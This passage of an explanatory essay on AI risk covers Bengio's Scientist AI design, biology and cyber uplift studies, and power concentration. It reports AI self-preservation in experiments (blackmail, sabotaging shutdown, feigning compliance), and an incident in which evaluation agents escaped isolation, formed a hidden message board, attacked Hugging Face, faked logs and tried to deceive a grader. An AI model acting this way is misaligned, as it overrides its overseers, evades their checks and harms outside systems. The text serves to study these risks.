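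LeCun thinks people will keep authority in any case. "We will still be their boss," he told Manyika, comparing future systems to a staff of diligent research assistants. But human assistants accept a boss because they need the salary, have lives outside work, and are subject to the law. Bengio and colleagues argue that this kind of cooperation rests on mutual benefit and a rough balance of power. They suggest invasive species as a better comparison than predator and prey. A predator needs its prey to survive, but an invader that does the same things as the native species, only better, does not need the natives. The comparison assumes a system with aims of its own, so it can't support the first premise, but it does explain why the outcome could be so bad if the other premises hold.

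### Scientist AI

The argument fails if any of its premises can be removed, and developers have some choice about which to remove. They can restrict what a system knows, what it can do, or how far ahead it can plan. Bengio proposes removing the system's goal. He calls this design Scientist AI, and his non-profit, LawZero, exists largely to build it.

Bengio wants a system that understands the world without wanting anything, much as a weather model predicts rain without preferring it. It should be able to do this for any question that can be put into words, including questions about agents. For example, it should be able to predict what a liar will do without lying itself. Its central component, which Bengio and his colleagues call the Predictor, takes a statement and some context from a user and returns the probability that the statement is true.

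Two features of LawZero's design are meant to keep the Predictor from acquiring goals, one for each stage of ordinary training. The first deals with imitation. An ordinary model trained on the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" learns that people write such things. LawZero's design records the sentence as a claim that a particular author made on a particular date, and treats the truth of the claim as a separate unknown. The Predictor then has to explain why people wrote what they wrote, and it can use human self-interest as an explanation without adopting it.

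The second feature, which Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance, is that training never favours a version of the Predictor because of what its answers caused after somebody used them. If developers scored a system that forecasts bank runs on how its published forecasts turned out, it could improve its score by publishing forecasts alarming enough to start a run. If they train it only on a fixed set of past data, it gains nothing that way. The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities one should hold after updating given prior beliefs on all the data.

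The paper contains a theorem about how likely this process is to produce a dangerous Predictor anyway. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into bands according to how well they do on the training objective. Within each band, some fraction is dangerous, meaning that its answers would lead to a specified harm with more than an acceptable probability, even behind a safety filter. They write *R* for the largest such fraction in any band before training, and *C* for the most by which training can multiply it. Then

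probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that in every band at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous, and that training multiplies that fraction by no more than a thousand. The risk is then at most one in a million.

They expect *R* to be tiny because a serious, deliberate harm would take many false answers that fit together, and random errors don't fit together that way. A Predictor would have to underestimate the danger of one step after another and keep its answers consistent throughout. They expect *C* to be modest because nothing in training rewards the harm.

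The inequality is close to simple algebra, as the authors say, so the argument depends on its two quantities, neither of which has a measured value. A sceptic will question *C* most. Training is a powerful search, and the internal machinery that makes a Predictor accurate may also tend to make it goal-directed. The authors argue against this, but they have to assume that any such effect stays within bounds. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says the team has proposed experiments to test them.

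The 2026 paper acknowledges other gaps. It specifies what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but doesn't provide a finished algorithm for it. The Predictor can be honest but still wrong when the data don't reveal a hazard. It might also hold information in a form that it can't put into words. This is part of an unsolved problem called eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a system to report what it "believes" rather than what a person would say. The authors think their design solves only part of this problem.

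Demand is another problem, because companies are selling agents and a Predictor is not one. Bengio has two answers. In the short term, the Predictor could serve as a guardrail. Before an ordinary agent acts, the Predictor would estimate the probability that the action will cause harm, and separate code would block the action if that probability is too high. The Predictor needs to forecast well to do this, but it doesn't need goals. In the longer term, he wants to build an agent out of the Predictor by asking it which action would probably achieve the user's aim while also meeting a safety condition. He told Wiblin that the same kind of mathematics could cover such an agent, but the published guarantee applies only to a single Predictor and doesn't cover the safety of agents built on top of it.

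Wiblin asked Bengio why companies aren't pouring money into Scientist AI if it would be more capable as well as more honest. Bengio said that they didn't really understand the idea, that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that competition kept them focused on small changes to their current methods. He thinks LawZero can reuse much of the existing technology and data. But training a frontier-scale version from scratch would cost billions of dollars, and LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors at the time of the interview. Even with the later award from Canada and Germany, it is well short of what it would need. Bengio did not promise that Scientist AI would be ready in time, but he said it would be irrational not to try with stakes this high.

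If LawZero's system works and arrives in time, the first premise would be false of that system but still true of everyone else's. Bengio recognised in 2023, before he had a design to offer, that knowing how to build a safe superintelligence doesn't stop someone from building an unsafe one. He expected competition between companies and between armed forces to favour more autonomous systems, in a process rather like natural selection. A customer can also remove the guardrail, or put the honest Predictor inside a loop that repeatedly queries it for the next step towards a terrible goal. Someone who wants AI to replace humanity could tell a system, in Bengio's words, to "fend for yourself".

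A safe design could still help indirectly. If countries can get most of the benefits without the dangerous kind of system, they give up less by agreeing not to build it. Bengio now thinks accidental loss of control may have a technical solution, and this has changed how he ranks the risks. He told Wiblin that a small group using AI to concentrate power was probably the more likely catastrophe.

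## Misuse and concentration of power

Bengio named three threats to the Security Council. Two of them, misuse and the concentration of power, do not require an AI with its own goals, because people intend the harm. Better alignment could make both worse, because a system that follows instructions more reliably is more useful to someone who intends harm.

### Biology: what novices can do with AI

Very few people want to kill large numbers of strangers, and very few have the training to do it with a virus. Hardly anyone has both the desire and the training, but an AI model that could supply the training would increase the number who do. Researchers call the difference a model makes to what someone can achieve "uplift", and they usually measure it by comparing people who have the model with people who have only the internet.

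The uplift is large on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on questions and coding problems from areas of biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. After statistical adjustment, novices with language models got over 17% right, compared with about 5% for those without. The headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, while accuracy itself rose somewhat more than threefold. The models made no clear difference in one test, which asked for long written answers about virology.

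Answering questions is very different from making something in a laboratory, and the early laboratory trials were tiny. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one with eight participants and another with ten. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a far larger trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 of them the best models of mid-2025, without the safety filters that companies normally add, and the other 76 the internet alone. For eight weeks, the participants worked unaided in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from.

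Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks and usually got further through the steps. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

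This result supports only limited conclusions in either direction. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The participants also had an easier job than an attacker would, since they did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. Because they were novice undergraduates, the trial can't measure whether experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to bridge gaps in their knowledge, a possibility that *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, raises.

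Researchers disagree about why so few people succeeded. One explanation is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and find hard to write down. If that is the obstacle, a better chatbot won't help much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this explanation against the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. In one task, the original figures suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right materials, which they could do at a computer, and that only 12 of them then succeeded at the bench. But the notebooks showed that many had used the wrong materials, and the transcripts showed that the models had often given bad advice. Only 29 people had used an approach that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41% instead of 21%.

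The higher figure is probably an overestimate, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. But the reanalysis makes the original result less reassuring. Bad advice from models that are now more than a year old was partly what held people back, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They argue that people can learn basic laboratory skills in weeks, and that only the judgment needed to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. In their view, those who count on tacit knowledge for protection fail to distinguish the two. The trial counts somewhat against their argument, at least for people without a teacher, because about 94% of the participants had not completed the core tasks after eight weeks in a good laboratory.

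### Cyberattacks: what models can do alone

The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger because a model can carry out the entire attack itself. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had several of them attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts.

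AISI has since built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and unlike with the earlier ones, AISI did not deliberately plant a way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks.

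The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Twelve successes out of twelve are also weak evidence about other networks. The model can probably break into Zero Energy nearly every time, but a flaw peculiar to it would have helped in all twelve runs.

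The lack of defenders probably matters most, and it hides the importance of speed. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's security team has a 10% chance each hour of detecting and removing an intruder. An attack lasting 42.6 hours would escape them about 1% of the time, and one lasting 15.4 hours about 20% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, would escape them about 57% of the time. The two models look equally successful without defenders because both always get in, but against this team the faster one would succeed about 18 times as often. AISI's test shows that the models can find a way in, and at what cost, but not how many alarms they would set off.

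OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for cyber capability, and AISI considers its result consistent with that rating. OpenAI uses the label for a model that can produce working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Tests on real software and hardware show some limits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of the challenges the firm graded Hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none that it graded Elite.

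### Whether defenders gain as much

If an AI model can find a flaw in a program, the program's maker can use the same model to find it first. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the industry signatories of an August 2026 letter expected more attacks, and more complicated ones, but also wrote that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses. In November, for example, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had seen no corresponding rise in attacks at that time.

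But a patch only works once someone installs it. A hospital first has to check that the new version doesn't break its equipment, and some old machines have no maker left to repair them. An attacker needs only one unpatched computer. Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so attacks would probably grow (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

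Three weeks after its chief's November warning, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the attackers often used cheap open models and exploited only known weaknesses. So far, then, AI has mostly made familiar attacks faster and cheaper, and the victims have been organisations that neglected basic security.

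### The weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at both companies found them while testing unreleased models. In their joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI say that the weaknesses have always existed and are not an immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the US government's newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. The companies told the US government about the weaknesses, but they have not named the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They now plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

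In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a reduced version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. By December, only five months later, weaknesses had been found in cryptography that people rely on.

This could still turn out well for defenders, who found the weaknesses first and are telling everyone to move off the affected methods. After the July results, the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at codebreaking. The world is switching to new cryptographic methods anyway, and AI can test them before everyone depends on them.

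However, two companies made the discovery independently in recent months, so another developer with a comparable model could probably make it too, and might keep it secret. Switching also doesn't protect messages that somebody has already copied. If the weaknesses affect encryption and the method gets out, whoever stored those messages could read them.

Outsiders have little information for judging how severe the flaws are. On 2 December the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, it and two other agencies said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both statements can be true if the flaws are serious but hardly anyone knows how to exploit them.

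### From capability to catastrophe

To cause a catastrophe through cyberattacks alone, an attacker would have to disable many essential systems at once, such as power, water and payments, and keep disabling them faster than people could repair them. One successful biological attack might be enough, because a contagious disease spreads by itself. The evidence of AI capability is nonetheless strongest for cyberattacks and weakest for biology.

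Modest AI help at every stage of a biological attack adds little to the overall chance of success for a long time and then a great deal, because every stage has to work. If an attack has five stages and an amateur has a 10% chance of completing each, the whole attempt works once in 100,000 tries. If AI multiplies each chance by 1.4, the best estimate from the laboratory trial, it works about five times in 100,000. That is still a very small chance, and nobody knows how many people would try. But if a later model raised each chance to 50%, the attempt would work about 3% of the time.

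By the same arithmetic, defending one stage well can keep the overall chance low. If suppliers turned away 99 of every 100 such buyers, the overall chance could not exceed 1%, however good the AI was. This is a reason not to treat a model's test scores as a forecast of attacks, and to check how well the remaining barriers work.

### From control of AI to power over people

In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio said that the concentration of power gets less attention than it deserves. He worries that AI could create or entrench monopolies, and that politicians could use it to tighten their hold on power against their opponents. The argument is that control of the best models leads to economic, political and finally military dominance. Nobody can test this in a laboratory, and there is less evidence for each successive step.

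A few people control access to powerful AI. In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos too dangerous for general release because the model had found thousands of unknown software flaws. The company shared it first with a small group of American technology firms, and the Bank of England had to press for access on behalf of British banks. *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Bengio's complaint that "private individuals are deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else". The Rupture Brief pointed out that in December only two companies and the officials they consulted knew where the internet's cryptography fails.

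The economic step is plausible but unproven. A company whose AI could do most paid work might sell it to every industry, or keep it and compete with every industry, and spend the profits on more computing power. Competition currently makes this difficult. Two companies found the cryptographic weaknesses separately, and Bengio estimated in April that the leading Chinese models were only about six months behind. A six-month lead is unlikely to sustain a monopoly unless automated research speeds up progress. Whether it will is conjecture, but if progress became ten times faster, a rival still six months behind would lack what now takes five years to develop.

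The political step is also conjecture. Rulers need soldiers who obey, officials who collect taxes and workers who turn up, and regimes have fallen when enough of these people refused. A ruler with machines that did all those jobs could ignore such refusals. The machines would need to be reliable and obedient, but not more intelligent than people. No government is close to being able to replace people in this way, and courts, elections and rival parties would be obstacles in many countries.

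The cyber and cryptography results suggest what a military advantage might look like. If only one state could read its rivals' secrets and enter their networks, it would have a great deal of leverage. To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, however, it would also need a way to neutralise that rival's weapons, and none of these results comes close to providing one.

It is also unclear whether companies or governments would end up with the power. Nolan reports that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain threat in a dispute over AI safeguards, and that Anthropic was fighting the decision in court, while the White House prepared to let federal departments use a version of Mythos. A state that can put this kind of pressure on an AI company is a check on the company, but it may also be more dangerous than the company if it controlled the AI itself, since it already has an army.

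### The dispute over open release

The remedies for these two threats conflict, as Bengio acknowledged in his 2025 talk. Letting only a few licensed developers run the most capable models, with filters on requests and records of who uses them, limits misuse but leaves those developers and whoever licenses them with a great deal of power. Publishing the models spreads that power more widely but makes misuse easier.

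Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform that OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026. One might expect the victim of such an attack to want powerful models locked away. But Delangue told the Security Council that the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He meant that attackers may outmatch defenders, and that a handful of companies and countries may leave all the others behind. He wants open-source tools to spread capability and control more widely. He also suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents did, so that others can learn from incidents. (Hugging Face depends on open models for its business, as the closed labs depend on closed ones.)

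The Mythos episode is good evidence for his case. A bank in a country that Anthropic had not chosen could not use the model to look for flaws in its own systems. With an open model, the bank would not need anyone's permission, no foreign government could cut off its access, and independent researchers could examine how the model worked.

Bengio has long supported open source, and he told Nolan that openness still has important benefits for transparency and democracy. But he warned that publishing a model that is good at hacking could give criminals that ability, since they can remove the safeguards. Nobody can recall a model once it is published. He thought open models could be even more dangerous than Mythos. He agrees with Delangue that companies should not decide alone who gets access, but he wants a public agency to oversee these decisions, much as the US Food and Drug Administration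 oversees medicines. He also wants an international agreement that includes China.

This answer moves power to governments without dispersing it. An agency that decides who may use the best AI would be very useful to the politicians Bengio worries about, so it matters a lot whether courts, legislatures and other countries could check it.

Delangue's position also has a weakness, because the asymmetries he lists need not shrink together. Open release narrows the gap between a few companies and everyone else, but the NCSC's autumn reports suggest that it may not narrow the gap between attackers and defenders. Attackers were already using cheap open models, while defenders were slower to use AI.

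Delayed release already happens, though nobody planned it. AISI found in 2026 that leading open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that this might not hold for the latest jumps in ability. Software makers can use the delay to find and repair flaws, although it is getting shorter. The delay helps much less in biology, because developing and distributing a vaccine can take longer.

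This is an argument for releasing strong coding models openly after a delay while placing lasting limits on dangerous biological abilities. One way to impose such limits is to remove hazardous material from the training data. AISI tested this on open protein models and found that it worked and was selective, but that further training might undo it.

Developers can also ask how much a release adds to what is already available. Before releasing its model Beam, the company Reflection tested whether Beam gave novices more help in planning a biological attack than the existing model Kimi K3 did. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial with no laboratory work and no statistically significant results. The comparison makes sense because withholding a model does little good if people can already get an equally helpful one. But if each developer compares its model only with the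 previous one and truthfully reports a 10% increase, ten releases multiply the help available to an attacker by 2.6.

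## What experiments and incidents with AI systems show

Bengio's argument about loss of control depends on the claim that training sometimes produces agents with goals their developers did not intend. Researchers can test this claim in a laboratory by building a situation in which misbehaving would give a model an advantage and counting how often it misbehaves. When an agent misbehaves in a real computer system, they can also reconstruct what happened. Laboratory experiments let researchers change one thing at a time, but only in invented situations. Real incidents avoid that limitation, but nobody sets them up to answer a scientific question, and the company responsible usually holds most of the records.

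### Laboratory tests of self-preservation

In Anthropic's 2025 experiment "Agentic Misalignment", models acting as an office assistant with access to a company's email found a plan to replace them and evidence that an employee was having an affair. Some models blackmailed the employee. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 55.1% of the time when it wrote that the events were real, and 6.5% of the time when it wrote that it was being evaluated. Written rules reduced the blackmail but did not prevent it.

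Models may behave better when they recognise a test, so good test results may not carry over to real use. But the experimenters did not control in which runs the model called the scenario real. A model absorbed in the story may be more likely both to call it real and to blackmail someone, without the first causing the second.

Other researchers gave models a series of maths problems and asked them partway through to shut down. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) recounts that some models overwrote the shutdown command, even after explicit instructions not to. Firmer instructions to allow the shutdown reduced the sabotage in most models but did not eliminate it. Telling a model that it would never run again raised the rate of sabotage modestly, and only in models that were already resisting.

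Zhang and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, then ran a much larger test. They define self-preservation as anything an agent does to block, delay or undo a decision to shut it down, replace it, restrict it or retrain it, whatever the agent's reason. They tested 15 models from six developers in 46 basic scenarios. In each, a simulated person gives an agent a decision to make about itself, and the agent can act through simulated tools. For 12 of the scenarios, the researchers also wrote eight variants, each weakening one pressure, such as how severe the consequences are for the agent or how likely anyone is to review its decision.

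In one scenario, an AI research assistant has to stop for a security update. It learns from its tools that stopping means permanent deletion and that probably nobody would notice if it carried on. The administrator leaves the decision to the assistant. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite said it would keep running in the background, and it never used the shutdown tool.

Across all the scenarios, agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of runs. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of the runs with self-preservation, the person did not get the outcome they needed. Agents resisted most when the decision was whether to give up access or computing power (69% of runs). In 43% of the runs with self-preservation, the agent appeared to comply in the conversation but, according to the log, had never taken the step it promised or claimed to have taken.

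The variants help to rule out ordinary unreliability, such as agents' frequent failure to do what they promise, as the explanation for that last figure. When the researchers changed the consequence from deletion to restriction, the share of runs in which self-preservation blocked the outcome fell from 24% to 12%. A merely careless agent would have failed about as often in both versions.

Zhang and colleagues wrote the scenarios to put pressure on the agents, so the 26.4% is not an estimate of how often agents in ordinary use resist being switched off. The scoring also depends on a judgment about what the person would choose if they knew the facts. If an administrator leaves a decision to an agent and the agent decides to carry on, it has not disobeyed anyone, but the administrator might well object strongly on finding out.

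Some agents justified their behaviour by citing their own fate, and others by citing the work that would suffer without them. The second kind resembles Russell's coffee robot, which stays on to finish its job. Lowering the stakes was the only change that reduced the first kind of case, while four other changes reduced the second. A developer who trained away one kind would not necessarily get rid of the other. Zhang and colleagues treat a model's stated reason as separate information because it may not be what drives the model's behaviour.

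The wording of a prompt can also matter a great deal. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct? (2025)* describes a simulated world in which energy is running out and each of two agents can attack the other or share. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the prompt presented the world as a game. These percentages are consistent with five attacks in six trials and one in six. With so few trials, a gap at least that large would turn up about 8% of the time even if the wording made no difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials under either wording, and GPT-4.1 never attacked.

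Results also conflict between laboratories. Zhang and colleagues report that a threat of deletion made Gemini 3 Pro scheme more in one set-up, but in another experiment a notice of permanent termination had no clear effect on how often agents broke a rule. The prospect of human oversight has raised misbehaviour in some settings and lowered it in others. Extrapolating from any single experiment is therefore risky.

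### The comparison with talking apes

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and researchers took this as evidence that she could combine words into new meanings. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimp, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers were prompting Nim without realising it, and funding for the field collapsed.

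They think research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, is repeating some of the same mistakes, including a reliance on anecdote. Commentators often repeat the story that GPT-4 pretended to be blind to trick a gig worker into solving a puzzle designed to keep out bots, but they seldom add that a researcher had suggested using the gig-work site and did the browsing for the model.

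Weak controls are another problem. In one widely cited study, models underperformed on tests after researchers had instructed or trained them to do so, and the researchers warned governments that models might hide their abilities. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the result is also consistent with models following instructions. They do accept that OpenAI's o3 often hacked its chess games, because it tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of them, but they object to counting a surprising move as a hack.

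Their criticism of the theory behind these studies is harder to answer. Researchers often tell a model to achieve a goal at all costs and then tell it to shut down. If it wavers between the two instructions, they report an attempt to avoid shutdown. But a model might waver in the same way if told to recommend one dessert and also told that another was better, and nobody would call that a threat to humanity. Summerfield and colleagues also object to psychological language. They compare a model to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster reveals little about what the actor believes or wants.

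The dessert example is a good argument against inferring a hidden drive to survive, but it is less reassuring about safety. People often give conflicting instructions, and it matters a lot whether an agent resolves the conflict by switching itself off or by disabling the switch. The actor comparison is limited too, because an actor playing a gangster has only a prop gun, while an agent with real tools can do what its character would do. Summerfield and colleagues say they want better methods because they take the risks seriously.

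Later researchers have addressed some of these criticisms. Zhang and colleagues weakened one pressure at a time, counted behaviour instead of attributing motives, and compared what agents said with what they did, but their scenarios are still fictional. *The Law of Stop (2026)*, an analysis of the governance of AI agents, says that experiments have reproduced resistance to interruption under controlled conditions, but that the dilemmas are stylised, models often suspect they are being tested, and no real-world base rates exist.

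Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of properties that might contribute to loss of control. They assessed whether each study measured what it was meant to, covered the whole property, and had results that would hold outside the experiment. They judged the evidence for strategic deception, reward hacking and self-preservation to be "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of harm. Two studies of whether models can copy themselves to other machines had conflicting results. The evidence leaned slightly against models having situational awareness, which is knowledge of what they are and what situation they are in.

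No study scored well on whether its results would hold in real use. The lead author works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, so the low grades do not come from a hostile critic. The grades cover only systems up to mid-2025.

Uuk and colleagues argue that stronger evidence on the most dangerous properties may be impossible to get responsibly. For example, nobody should release a model onto the internet to find out whether it will spread. This is true, but explaining why evidence is missing doesn't supply any, and the lack of it makes the claim harder to prove or refute. A test of this kind happened by accident in the summer of 2026.

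### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent had to attack a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a secret string as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, without internet access. It had also left out many of the safeguards it uses in its products, to see the models' full ability.

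Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another.

The trouble began during training in May, when agents found ways to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this late that month, but the people who responded to an outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. They fixed the faults they had found, and the tests resumed.

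On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could see it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reconstructs what followed. Over the next few days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI called METR's figure accurate. Roughly 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of the already released GPT-5.6 Sol.

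METR and Redwood Research told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents had worked out how to produce the test answers within hours of finding one another. They could have submitted those answers for full marks. But some had read a paper about ExploitGym, and they acted as if a scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. They spent nearly all their effort on fooling this check, which OpenAI had never implemented. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the check worked, although press reports often describe the attack as a search for the answers.

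This bears on whether training produces systems that pursue a good score or only systems with odd habits, an open question in Bengio's argument. An agent that merely had a habit of fetching secret strings would have stopped once it had one, but many of these agents continued for days to satisfy a grader they had only read about. OpenAI also found that complicated forms of cheating became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training reinforced them. The feedback loop that Bengio and colleagues describe in theory therefore seems to have operated in practice.

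The agents also tried to hide what they had done. METR found faked records of actions in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All the fakes it saw were small trials, though skilful ones would be harder to spot. Other agents tried to delete or rewrite their logs, apparently without success. METR links this concealment to the scorer the agents imagined. Deceiving a scorer is a narrower aim than evading a company's security staff, but many of the same techniques would work for both.

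Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. One held back because the attack would mean unauthorised harm to real systems, then continued after another agent posted the word "GO". Others refused. One described the activity as "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Agents obstructed each other's work, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. As a group, the agents were persistent and resourceful, but they did not behave as though they shared a single plan.

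Early on 12 July, a large share of the attacking agents stopped running at the same moment. METR thinks some outside process probably ended their runs, but does not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out most of the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents were still active inside its own network, where they gained full control of a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the cause, and two days later it announced that it was responsible.

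### What the investigators could examine

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts and invited the team back twice to fill gaps. The investigators believe these records cover the great majority of what the agents did on the message board.

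OpenAI also limited the period covered to 26 June–13 July, which left out the training in May and the later compromise of its own network. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which did not include how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. Redwood Research adds that the team could not query the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers. OpenAI could redact anything that was not public, though METR states that no undisclosed redaction was important to the conclusions.

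The investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that these agents made errors and adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, and could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading.

The 700 attackers count as fewer than 700 independent pieces of evidence, because nearly all were copies of the same model and they were reading each other's messages. If one persuasive message drew in 100 agents, their choices were closer to one decision than to 100. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never joined the board, and the investigators' data cover only those that did. The incident therefore proves that such an attack can happen, but it can't be used to estimate how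 often.

### Other incidents

Other cases soon came to light. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* notes that Anthropic went back over its own tests and found three intrusions it had missed, and that Meta made a similar disclosure. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* gives a later tally that includes four cases at Anthropic, Google's Gemini hacking three companies during testing in May, and an OpenAI agent entering a non-public part of an Australian government health portal. It also cites an Axios report that companies and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour.

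These disclosures make it hard to blame a single faulty model or careless company. The last figure is less informative than it seems, because a trivial shortcut and a break-in may each count as one incident, and nobody has published the number of runs without an incident.

Carelessness contributed a good deal to some of the cases. According to Tech Policy Press, the three intrusions that Anthropic found came from test environments that were left unsealed "due to a misunderstanding". But OpenAI's agents improvised a hidden message board more than once. LawAI reports that they also took over a German wiki to use as one, so the behaviour did not depend on one faulty piece of internal software. METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies in its Frontier Risk Report, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

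### Misalignment or corporate misconduct

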